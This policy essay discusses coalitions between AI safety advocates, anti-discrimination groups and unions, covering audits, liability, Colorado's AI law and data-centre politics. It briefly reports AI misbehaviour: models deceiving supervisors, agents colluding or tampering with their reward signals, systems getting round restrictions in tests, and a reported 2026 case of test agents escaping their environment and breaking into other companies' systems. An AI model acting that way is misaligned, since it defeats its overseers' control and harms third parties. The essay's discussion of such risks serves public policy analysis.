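Allies who disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control need demands that each would support even if the other's fears turned out to be baseless. To check a demand, they can write it as a clause in a bill, specifying which companies it binds and which events trigger it. They can then ask what the clause would do for someone whom biased software turns down for a job, and about a system that could help build a biological weapon. If it helps with only one of these cases, the group concerned with the other would be supporting it as a favour, which is acceptable but should be recognised by both groups.

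### Five demands that could serve both

Independent audits are the obvious demand for AI safety advocates and anti-discrimination groups to share. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The vendor replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. This dispute was possible only because an outsider had the data.

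Auditors for catastrophic risk test whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, break into computer networks or deceive its supervisors. They mostly test each new model at a handful of companies, whereas auditors of hiring software have to check how each employer uses it. A single law can cover both kinds of audit if it sets rules for the auditors, including who pays them, what access they get and whether they may publish. If it prescribes particular tests instead, the partners will probably compete to get their own tests included.

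A duty to report incidents needs more careful wording. A law that defines an incident as an accident or security breach would miss most discrimination, which may be visible only across many decisions. Someone refused a loan, for example, cannot tell from one refusal whether the bank's software refuses people like them more often. Colorado's original AI Act gave companies 90 days to report algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general. AI safety advocates also need the definition to cover near misses, such as a system that gets round its restrictions during a test. Anti-discrimination groups usually want reports published, but safety advocates may want some kept confidential, because an account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else repeat it.

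Developer liability works better against discrimination than against catastrophe. The victims of a biased system can often be identified, and can sue for sums a company is able to pay. The main obstacle is that the developer and the employer blame each other. Colorado's replacement law divides fault between them and cancels contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). After a catastrophe, however, a company can lose no more than it owns, and there may be nobody left to bring a claim. AI safety advocates therefore also need measures that are of little use in discrimination cases, such as compulsory insurance or penalties for taking risks that happened not to cause harm.

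AI safety advocates need stronger whistleblower protection more than anti-discrimination groups do. Discrimination is already illegal, so American law gives some protection to employees who report it. Someone who reports that a new model is dangerously capable may be describing something lawful, which many whistleblower laws do not cover. People in both camps have clashed with AI companies over what they could say publicly. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper (she says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned), and in 2024 former OpenAI employees objected to agreements that barred them from criticising the company. A clause that protects reports of serious danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law, would help AI safety advocates most and would not disadvantage their partners.

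Anti-discrimination groups and AI safety advocates both support limits on concentrated corporate power, for partly different reasons. Anti-discrimination groups worry that if most large employers buy screening software from one company, an applicant the software misjudges will be rejected by all of them. AI safety advocates worry more that a few rich companies will write their own rules, or that whoever controls the most advanced systems will gain power that nobody can check. But some safety advocates think a few developers are easier to watch than many, and that more competitors would mean more pressure to skip precautions. The two camps can therefore agree more easily on restricting AI companies' lobbying than on breaking the companies up.

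### Which problems researchers in both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in 3,555 research papers. They took 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics, and 1,780 on AI safety from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four ways of dealing with the tension between the fields:

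- Radical confrontation, in which researchers try to discredit the other field.
- Disengagement, in which they ignore it.
- Compartmentalised coexistence, in which the two share conferences or coalitions but each pursues its own agenda.
- Critical bridging, in which they set out where they disagree and work together on problems they share.

A joint letter to Congress in which each group adds its own paragraph is a form of coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that coexistence helps build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. But they warn that problems shared by both fields can then go unaddressed by either, and that each field may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing its own work.

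They had a language model score every paper they could get in full for how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the group includes any paper that scored low on both measures, even technical papers with no reason to mention the other field. The scores are only moderately reliable. Agreement between the researchers' own scores and the model's was at first 0.48 and 0.38 on the two measures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements.

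Even so, papers that combine the two fields seem rarer than papers that use vocabulary from both. Roytburg and Miller found keywords from both fields in 9.5% of their papers, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's coexistence and bridging papers together make up under 4% of theirs. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, at 1.48%, than in safety papers, at 0.34% (about 26 papers against six), which fits Häggström's impression that the hostility is lopsided.

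Ethics and safety papers share problems such as the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions, benchmarks that do not measure what they are supposed to, secrecy about training data, malicious use, and weak governance. Researchers in the two fields approach these problems differently. On governance, for example, ethics papers stress liability and accountability, while safety papers stress whether systems are technically reliable. Only ethics papers deal much with facial recognition or with people who cannot appeal against a decision, and only safety papers deal much with AI agents that collude or tamper with their own reward signals.

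The most useful result for campaigners concerns public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reporting. It appears in 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the two fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do so. It also appears in seven of the 26 ethics papers that attack the safety field. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that an AI safety advocate looking for a partner on audits might do better to approach an ethics researcher who criticises the safety field than one who is sympathetic to it.

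### Demands that pull the groups apart

Licensing is the clearest point of conflict. Under a typical proposal, a company would need government permission to train a model above a certain size, and would lose that permission if it ignored safety rules. AI safety advocates see this as a way for the state to stop a dangerous project before it is finished. To many anti-discrimination groups, it looks like government protection for the companies that already dominate the industry, and a licence would not regulate how a landlord uses the finished product. Legislators could attach bias tests to the licence or pass stronger competition law alongside it. Both would help, but licensing would still work partly by keeping the number of developers small.

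The groups also disagree about open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A company cannot recall an open model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards, so many AI safety advocates want to restrict the release of the most capable models. But outside researchers can examine an open model for bias without the company's permission, and small organisations can use it without depending on a supplier that may change its terms. Some of the bridging papers discuss both misuse and who controls AI, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that technical answers are still missing. Staged release is a possible compromise. A developer would first give access to vetted researchers, including those who study discrimination, and would publish the model only if tests found no severe danger. Partners would still have to agree on who vets the researchers.

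Safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work that found that filtering toxic speech from language models can bias them against marginalised groups. A law that requires companies to block harmful output could therefore harm some of the people an anti-discrimination group represents, unless it also requires companies to check whom the filter affects.

Partners who agree on every rule can still disagree about how regulators should spend their time and money. Suppose an agency has a fixed number of technical staff, and testing one new frontier model takes as much staff time as checking five hiring systems. Each model tested then means five fewer hiring systems checked. The usual remedy is to ask for separate budgets and named teams in the bill itself, because an agency head with a single budget will have to choose between the two kinds of work, and will probably choose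 whichever is in the news.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have long argued that AI safety advocates take attention away from people whom AI already harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. If the critics are right, an anti-discrimination group that allies with safety advocates helps draw attention away from its own cause.

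*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of the claim. It reports three online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and job loss, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. All groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

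The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also went up slightly. In every group in the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

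One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, and a rough calculation from its published P value rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differed. The safest conclusion is that a few headlines about existential risk distract people little, if at all, from immediate harms.

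A much smaller survey, by a participant in an AI safety course, varied the order in which 82 people thought about AI safety and AI bias. Thinking about safety first did not reduce any of three measures of concern about bias, and was associated with somewhat higher support for policies against bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). People who worried more about safety also tended to worry more about bias (a correlation of 0.28). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, and the survey could easily have missed a modest distraction effect. Its results point in the same direction as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments but add little to them.

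Extinction may hold the public's attention less well than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that appeals about jobs and children mobilised them most, and appeals about existential risk least.

But none of this settles how funders and legislators behave. Survey respondents can raise their ratings of both dangers at once, while a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two projects, and a committee with time for only one AI bill this session has to choose one. A legislator who votes for a law on biological weapons may also tell voters that she has dealt with AI and move on. But fear of extinction may attract donors who would never have funded work on bias, and their money would not reduce the funding for that work. To find out, researchers would need to follow grants, hearings and agency budgets over several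 years and compare them with what would probably have happened otherwise.

Conference papers offer some evidence that AI safety research has not grown by shrinking the share of ethics research, though ethics might have grown faster on its own. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Papers about race stayed at 5–7% of ethics research, with 69 in 2025. The counts also imply that the conferences roughly tripled the number of papers they accepted, which left room for both fields. Time in Congress cannot expand in the same way, so safety and anti-discrimination proposals may compete for it.

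### The campaign against "woke AI"

Discrimination by AI is now a much more partisan issue among American politicians than catastrophic risk is. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI.

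The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protection from outputs that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings, and a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. These were real failures, and people who want fair software can object to them too. The order is also narrower than Trump's speech about "woke Marxist lunacy" (Axios, 2025). It covers only what the government buys, says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, and lets vendors meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing their instructions to the model.

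The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the order a "nightmare for civil liberties" that pressures companies to build in the administration's own ideology. The order's definition of DEI also creates a practical problem for vendors, because it covers both discrimination by race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that adjusts its model after finding racial bias could reasonably be unsure whether the change follows the order or violates it.

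Officials were removing fairness from technical guidance too. In March 2025, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards for industry, had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the July order, recommended deleting references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The plan's supporters say government standards should not promote contested social aims. Critics reply that companies lose a common method for testing whether their products discriminate.

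The same plan kept government testing of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI safety advocates therefore had something to lose in 2025 if they associated too closely with the fairness campaign. But the deletion of "AI safety" along with "AI fairness" suggests that keeping their distance may not protect them, because officials who dislike one term may not distinguish it from the other.

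### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado has had the longest fight over a state law against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when building or using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies using such systems would also have had to assess the systems' effects every year. Supporters wanted companies to look for bias before it hurt anyone, since people turned down by software rarely have the evidence to complain. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates criticised the law, and legislators delayed it until June 2026.

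Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the act in April 2026, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech by forcing it to redesign the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's idea of fairness. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

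The Justice Department argued that requiring a company to prevent unintended differences between groups forces it to consider race and sex, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts. Supporters can answer that a bank could comply without treating any applicant differently because of race, for example by finding that postcodes drive its refusals and dropping them from the model. The department also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity, which is harder to answer. Attorney General Pam Bondi said such laws advance a "radical, far left worldview", according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

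No court has decided any of this. On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved an agreement in which the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the act, or any replacement, until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. Legislators then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Democrats controlled both chambers, so the original act lost support from its own side while also under attack from the other.

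The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It still does more than require notice, though Tech Times calls it a notice-only law. According to Jones Walker, people who get an unfavourable decision can have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for review by a trained person who can overrule the software. Companies also remain liable under the state's existing discrimination law.

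State AI laws still face opposition. In July 2026, the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws that make companies alter truthful AI output. The statement named Colorado's act, which the state had already replaced. EFF (2026) and two other groups objected that the statement would let the agency judge which speech is accurate, that only Congress can displace state law in this way, and that the statement's vagueness invites officials to pressure companies. Businesses have made more practical requests. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, for an estimate of the cost and at least a year to comply after the state published final rules.

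By late November 2026, Colorado had adopted its final rules, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). This started a 28-day period in which xAI may ask the court to block the law. The main requirements apply from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general cannot enforce them until 14 days after the court rules on any such request.

Neither Colorado law was written to prevent catastrophe, but some of the arguments against the original act could also threaten AI safety laws. The equal protection argument threatens only rules about discrimination. But if a court accepts that a state violates free speech by making a company change its model's answers, companies could use that ruling against a law requiring models to refuse to give instructions for making a pathogen. Such instructions may also be truthful, so the FTC's statement could threaten safety laws too. AI safety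 advocates can oppose the free speech argument and the FTC's argument in court or in comments to the agency without endorsing Colorado's approach to discrimination, and Republicans who worry about biological weapons could join them.

### Encode

Encode shows that one organisation can hold both aims. Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old in California, founded it as Encode Justice in 2020 to campaign against Proposition 25. This ballot measure would have replaced cash bail with software predictions of whether a defendant was likely to flee or reoffend, and Revanur feared that the software would treat Black defendants unfairly. Voters rejected the measure, which gave the group its first success. The bail industry had also campaigned against it, for its own reasons.

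Encode later took up catastrophic risk while continuing to work on present harms. It co-sponsored California's AI safety bill in 2024, and in 2026 it signed the letter to Congress on workers' rights. It can point to this history when critics say that people who fear future AI ignore those whom AI hurts today. Encode is also a youth organisation, whose members can expect to live with both biased software and the more powerful systems that follow, so they have less reason than most to see the two as competing concerns.

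Because Encode pursues both aims, its leaders can settle internally a trade-off that two separate groups would have to negotiate. But supporters who joined to fight bias may feel neglected when staff spend a year on a bill about catastrophic risk, and Republicans may judge its safety work by its origins. The organisation has since dropped "Justice" from its name, which makes those origins less obvious to conservative legislators, whether or not that was the reason.

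## Finding common demands with unions

Encode's members can worry about both biased software and dangerous models without losing income. Union members have wages at stake, and AI affects them in different ways. An electrician may get two years' work building data centres for AI models, while a voice actor loses jobs to the same models. Both may belong to unions in the same federation, so AI safety advocates need demands that neither union will block.

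### What unions ask for

Unions mainly want a say before an employer starts using AI. In its October 2025 principles, the AFL-CIO asks employers to negotiate over new technology before adopting it. For workers whose jobs are cut anyway, it wants advance notice, retraining, income support and help finding other work. It also wants a person to review automated decisions, and workers to have a right to appeal decisions on hiring, firing, pay, discipline and schedules. Companies would have to get consent and pay before training AI on creative workers' output. Delegates at the federation's June 2026 convention resolved to require bargaining over technological change, according to *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* by North Shore AFL-CIO, a local branch.

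British unions make similar demands and are more specific about money. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a submission to a parliamentary committee by the union federation TUC, asks the government to extend statutory bargaining to the introduction of AI. Employers would have to assess the effects of AI on their workforce and keep a person in charge of high-risk decisions. To give workers a share of the gains, the TUC would let them elect a third of the directors in firms with more than 250 employees, and would tax wealth and capital gains more heavily. It cites research finding that labour's share of income had fallen in the parts of Europe with more AI patents. Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's policy lead on AI, writes in *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy* that workers could also take their share as shorter hours.

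### Where union and safety demands meet

Unions and AI safety advocates both want people to be able to overrule machines. In 2016, Britain's Legal Aid Agency introduced software, without consulting its caseworkers, to assess barristers' fee claims. The software's error rate was 19%, compared with 3% for the caseworkers, and Cantwell-Corn reports that a union representative was central to finding the problem. People who work beside a system every day are well placed to notice when it goes wrong. The AFL-CIO wants them to be able to override it without retaliation, especially when lives depend on the decision.

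This kind of control begins when an employer starts using a system, which may be too late for AI safety advocates. An opinion article in Common Dreams recounts how, in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so a union contract at a hospital or a newspaper could not have stopped them. A shared demand would therefore also have to cover the developer's own staff, for example by letting any employee halt a test without risking dismissal.

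The AFL-CIO wants AI companies as well as employers to face financial penalties for harming workers or the public. Unions have a particular reason to care who is liable, because it can be the workers themselves. According to research that the TUC cites, British social workers who use AI to transcribe their meetings remain legally responsible for the accuracy of the notes, including any false content the software adds. A union might be satisfied if the employer took over this responsibility, but AI safety advocates need the developer to bear some of the cost, because only the developer can change the model.

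Unions and AI safety advocates agree less about the pace of AI than it seems. A duty to bargain slows the use of AI, because a hospital, for example, has to agree terms with its nurses before it can install a new system. It doesn't slow the training of more powerful models, which is what worries AI safety advocates most. Slower sales might eventually leave developers with less money for training, but this is a roundabout way to reduce the risk.

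Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to combine the two agendas in one bill. It would stop construction of AI data centres until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, benefits workers, and does not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes this as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" and cites the 2023 pause letter in support. The House version, introduced in June, would also ban the expansion of existing data centres, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the bill would limit how fast AI can grow more than it would limit what AI companies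 do now.

Other cases divide the two groups. Suppose a company builds an accounting system that always obeys its operator, cannot help anyone make a weapon, and costs a tenth of an accountant's salary. It could pass every test that AI safety advocates have proposed and still put thousands of union members out of work. Now suppose another company wants to train a model that many experts consider dangerous, and promises to hire union labour to build the training site. The construction unions may well support the project.

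Someone can also accept most of what unions want while rejecting the main safety demand. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* takes extreme risks from AI seriously and calls for the government to redistribute the gains and protect workers from sudden job losses. But it opposes limits on AI development because, it argues, Britain depends on American technology investment. A government that followed this advice could satisfy the TUC on several points while doing nothing about the pace of frontier development.

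### The building trades and the data centres

At its convention, the AFL-CIO told politicians to choose between standing with Big Tech and standing with working people (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Its construction unions have so far done both. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers (NABTU, 2026). They also agreed to work together on "policy development" and "project entitlement", meaning getting permission to build. OpenAI promised to support a non-profit that NABTU had helped create to bring people into apprenticeships.

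The first big project, a campus in Michigan for OpenAI and the software company Oracle, followed within weeks. It should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople during construction, under a labour agreement described in NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, denies that such jobs are temporary. He says in Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) that "scores of people, if not hundreds" will maintain and upgrade the data centres for as long as they operate. If that holds in Michigan, most of the 2,500 will need another project when this one is finished, so their unions have a reason to want construction to continue.

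Data centres account for only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but some local unions now depend on them. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports officials' estimates that data centres provide at least 40% of the hours that building trades members work around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in Washington. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200. Unions have lobbied against a moratorium in Maine, stricter standards in Illinois and the end of a tax exemption in Virginia.

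Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the UA, argues that his members would achieve nothing by refusing to build data centers, because "the data centers would still be getting built". This is a good reason not to boycott the work, but a weaker one to oppose a federal moratorium, which would also stop non-union contractors. The UA opposes a moratorium too. After a senior House Democrat backed one in July 2026, the union urged members in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) to fight such proposals at every level of government. The electricians' union, which has about 900,000 members, had already asked its members to lobby Congress against a ban.

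The building trades accept some regulation. In January 2026, NABTU (2026) supported a Senate bill setting labour standards for data centre construction. They object to rules that would reduce construction, but have no obvious reason to object to rules on what companies run in the finished data centres.

Unions whose members use AI, or compete with it, are more critical, but few of them have backed a moratorium. Bloomberg Law found that about six union leaders stood beside Sanders when he called for one in April, but only two explicitly supported a slowdown. Those two came from National Nurses United, which had endorsed the bill, and the Association of Flight Attendants, which had not. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), was also there, but later said her union wanted safeguards rather than a moratorium and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor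 family". The AFT has a partnership with Microsoft, so the building trades are not the only unions with ties to the industry.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), the public employees' union AFSCME accuses cash-strapped officials of using AI as an excuse to cut services, eliminate jobs and outsource work. Creative workers worry about income as well as employment. In a British survey of 10,000 creative workers, cited by the TUC, 32% of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI, and 86% of authors said it had reduced their earnings.

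In June, the AFL-CIO settled on a compromise that asked for union labour on data centres, for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for more safeguards at work. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, said the compromise fell short.

The joint letter to Congress of spring 2026 shows which groups the compromise can bring together. The Writers Guild of America West, the AFT, the Communications Workers and AFSCME signed it with three AI safety organisations, according to the Economic Policy Institute's list of signatories. The building trades unions did not sign in their own names, but the federation they belong to did. The letter does not demand a halt to data centre construction, which probably made this possible.

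AI safety advocates who want the AFL-CIO's support would therefore do better to ask for limits on dangerous training runs than for a ban on data-centre construction. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, opposes a moratorium partly because hospitals and universities need data centres, and a rule covering only the few most powerful models would not restrict those. Such a rule could still reduce investment in new sites, which would concern construction unions, but their leaders would find it harder to tell members that it was meant to abolish their jobs.

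### How strong the evidence on job losses is

The evidence so far supports concern about particular groups of workers better than it supports forecasts of mass unemployment. The TUC cites a King's College London study which found that British firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI had reduced employment by 4.5% on average. Junior jobs fell by 5.8%, while average pay in these firms rose by more than £1,300. In a survey by the think tank IPPR, one worker in 25 said they had lost a job because of AI, though people who lose their jobs can't always tell why. Other research gives less reason for concern. In one trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, though they used early-2025 tools that have since been surpassed. Economists also disagree about what exposure to AI means for workers, because a worker whose tasks AI speeds up may become more valuable, and cheaper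 services may attract enough customers to need more staff. The TUC itself describes the effects on work as generally uncertain.

AI safety advocates would take a risk by basing an alliance with unions on a forecast of mass unemployment. If the jobs survived, opponents could say that people who were wrong about unemployment are probably wrong about extinction too, although the two predictions have little to do with each other. A wrong forecast would hurt unions less, because notice, bargaining and human review are useful even if AI replaces hardly any workers. A campaign can make those demands without the forecast.

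### The labour alliance against nuclear power

Half a century ago, opponents of nuclear power faced the industry's claim that Americans would have no work without hundreds of new reactors. Many construction unions agreed with the industry. Environmentalists for Full Employment began in 1975, after a council of labour and community leaders campaigning for full employment left environmentalists out, according to SNAC's archive record, *Environmentalists for Full Employment records, 1969-1984*. In May 1976, unions, environmentalists and civil rights activists met at Black Lake in Michigan. *Spirit of Black Lake* (2018), a history of the meeting, quotes a speaker who wanted them all to support full employment, income maintenance and a fairer distribution of wealth. Environmentalists who wanted help against reactors would thus have had to support a large economic programme.

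EFFE first challenged the industry's job figures. Clamshell Alliance's *EFFE, Jobs, Energy & the Clam* (2024) is a memoir by EFFE's director, who naturally presents the group's work in a good light. He says EFFE found that government officials had never studied how many jobs reactors created. EFFE argued that the same money would create far more jobs, and more stable ones, if the government spent it on energy efficiency and solar power. Its 48-page pamphlet on jobs and energy went through four printings, and in March 1978 EFFE helped organise two days of congressional hearings on the subject.

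The group also studied who made decisions inside the AFL-CIO and concluded that the building trades set the federation's energy policy, with help from its president, George Meany, a former plumber. EFFE therefore took its figures to unions with little say in this policy, such as the auto workers, machinists and public employees, so that their leaders could challenge the building trades with evidence.

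EFFE offered help in return by pressing environmental groups to support labour law reform and a boycott of the textile company J. P. Stevens, according to Askin's March 1981 article *Labor's disenchantment with nuclear power*. During a 33-week strike at a uranium plant in Ohio, the operator kept the plant running with managers and office workers. The strikers and the environmentalists demanded that the government close it until the strike ended, because untrained staff endangered the neighbourhood. This was an unusually good common demand, since the strikers wanted their jobs back and the environmentalists wanted competent people in charge of the uranium.

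Even so, the effort seemed doomed to Askin until the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in March 1979. Two months later, the machinists' president was still the only leader of a major union who supported a moratorium on nuclear power. In June, the board of the United Auto Workers voted to oppose new reactors until all safety questions were resolved. The Mine Workers also strengthened their opposition, though coal miners had an interest in fewer reactors.

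In October 1980, nearly 1,000 trade unionists met in Pittsburgh for the National Labor Conference for Safe Energy and Full Employment, which nine unions sponsored. On the first night, members of local building trades unions came in through the hotel kitchen to disrupt it. Auto workers, machinists, coal miners and public employees faced them and chanted "No nukes". According to the director of Environmentalists for Full Employment (EFFE), many of the intruders stayed for the weekend and took part in the workshops. EFFE held a second conference the next year in Gary, Indiana.

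The building trades fought back in other ways too. Peter Brennan, who led New York's construction unions, told a pro-nuclear rally of 8,000 people at a Colorado weapons factory that "the kooks want to take your jobs away". The company that ran the factory had paid for part of the rally. In 1979 Robert Georgine, the head of the AFL-CIO's building trades, threatened to reconsider his support for nuclear power because energy companies were lobbying against union wages on federal projects, but Askin reports that he soon recommitted himself to the industry. Some members were punished for raising safety concerns. A carpenter on Long Island lost his post as shop steward after he testified in court about bad welds and concrete at the Shoreham reactor. At the Indian Point plant near New York City, workers suspended a steward who had asked an anti-nuclear group to help him arrange a talk on radiation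 and health.

The results were mixed. The AFL-CIO's 1977 policy relied on coal and nuclear fuel, but within a few years the federation was also calling for a large commitment to solar power. It still supported nuclear power, and its new president, Lane Kirkland, said that halting it would endanger the economy. EFFE had more success with individual unions and in places where workers themselves felt threatened. In northern Indiana, a utility planned to build the Bailly reactor next to a steel mill with about 8,000 workers. Local steelworkers became leading opponents, and the utility abandoned the reactor in 1981. EFFE's director credits them with its defeat, but its costs had also risen sharply during years of delay. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, before most of these unions changed their position, so the alliance was responsible for only a small part of the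 industry's decline.

EFFE could tell construction workers that an electrician who lost work on a reactor might in principle install solar panels instead, and it had figures on how many jobs that would create. AI safety advocates have no comparable building programme for electricians who wire data centres, and they would probably need one before asking the building trades to accept a halt. They do have an advantage over EFFE with other unions, because AI may do the work of machinists or teachers, which reactors did not. Those unions therefore have more reason to challenge the building trades than they had in 1980.

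The anti-nuclear campaigners also took care not to make enemies of workers on the site. During the 1977 occupation of the Seabrook reactor site in New Hampshire, they debated whether to stay into Monday morning and keep the construction workers out. They voted to leave before then, after EFFE's director argued against staying because he hoped to win such workers over. Protesters outside a data centre also have to choose whether to block the people who work there.

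### Whether unemployment belongs in a safety campaign

Some people who worry about extinction think labour issues are irrelevant to AI safety. One reader of Transformer's article on widening the movement objected that unemployment is "not a *safety* problem; it's a governance problem". The reader argued that extinction would affect everyone, so unemployed people have no special claim to representation in AI safety. A system that acts against its overseers also differs from one that takes someone's job.

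The writer in Common Dreams, a veteran of left-wing campaigns, sees a single struggle, much as McCoy of Humans First does. He argues that AI gives companies new power over workers, and that the same uncontrolled race could end in human extinction. Even a system that perfectly obeys a profit-seeking company, he says, may be badly misaligned with what people need. He wants unions to make democratic control of AI a central demand. But voters with that control could still choose to build dangerous systems, especially if they feared another country would do so first.

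A better reply is that employers and governments listen to ordinary people because they need them. Workers can strike because employers need their labour, and governments depend on people to pay taxes and staff the army. If AI did nearly all of this work, people could gradually lose their influence, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction. AI safety advocates call this gradual disempowerment, and some regard it as a form of losing control, which would make mass replacement of workers itself a safety problem. But the argument concerns a world in which employers hardly need people, and giving call-centre staff notice of redundancy would do little to prevent that.

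The objection is therefore mostly right about ordinary job losses, but a union and an AI safety group can still form an alliance. They can support the same clause on testing or liability without agreeing on whether unemployment is a safety problem, and the union can promote retraining and redundancy pay in a separate bill. If a journalist asks the safety group how many jobs AI will destroy, its spokesperson can say that economists disagree and refer the journalist to the union.

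## Choosing the form of the alliance

A union and an AI safety group that want the same clause can lobby for it without appearing together, or they can set up a joint organisation with its own staff and budget. Most alliances over AI fall somewhere in between. Partners in a closer alliance can usually do more together, but they lose some control over their message, and opponents can more easily blame each of them for the others' views.

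The table lists six forms, from loosest to closest. The order is only rough because groups that oppose the same bill may have less contact with each other than groups that march together, but they have to keep up their opposition for months instead of an afternoon.

| Form | What partners commit to | Who controls the message | How easily one can leave | Blame for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
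| Separate campaigns | Not attacking each other | Each group | At any time, often unnoticed | Very little |
| Joint statement | One text | Whoever drafts it | Easily before publication, awkwardly afterwards | Some, for appearing on the same list |
| Joint protest | A date, a route and a list of speakers | The organisers, but also every speaker and placard | Easily, once the day is over | A lot on the day, because photographs show everyone together |
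| Joint opposition to a bill | Defeating the bill | Each group, except in shared letters | Easily, though a separate deal angers the others | Little |
| Co-sponsorship of a bill | A text and its amendments, often for a year or more | The legislator and the sponsors | With difficulty while the bill is moving | A lot for the bill, less for other views |
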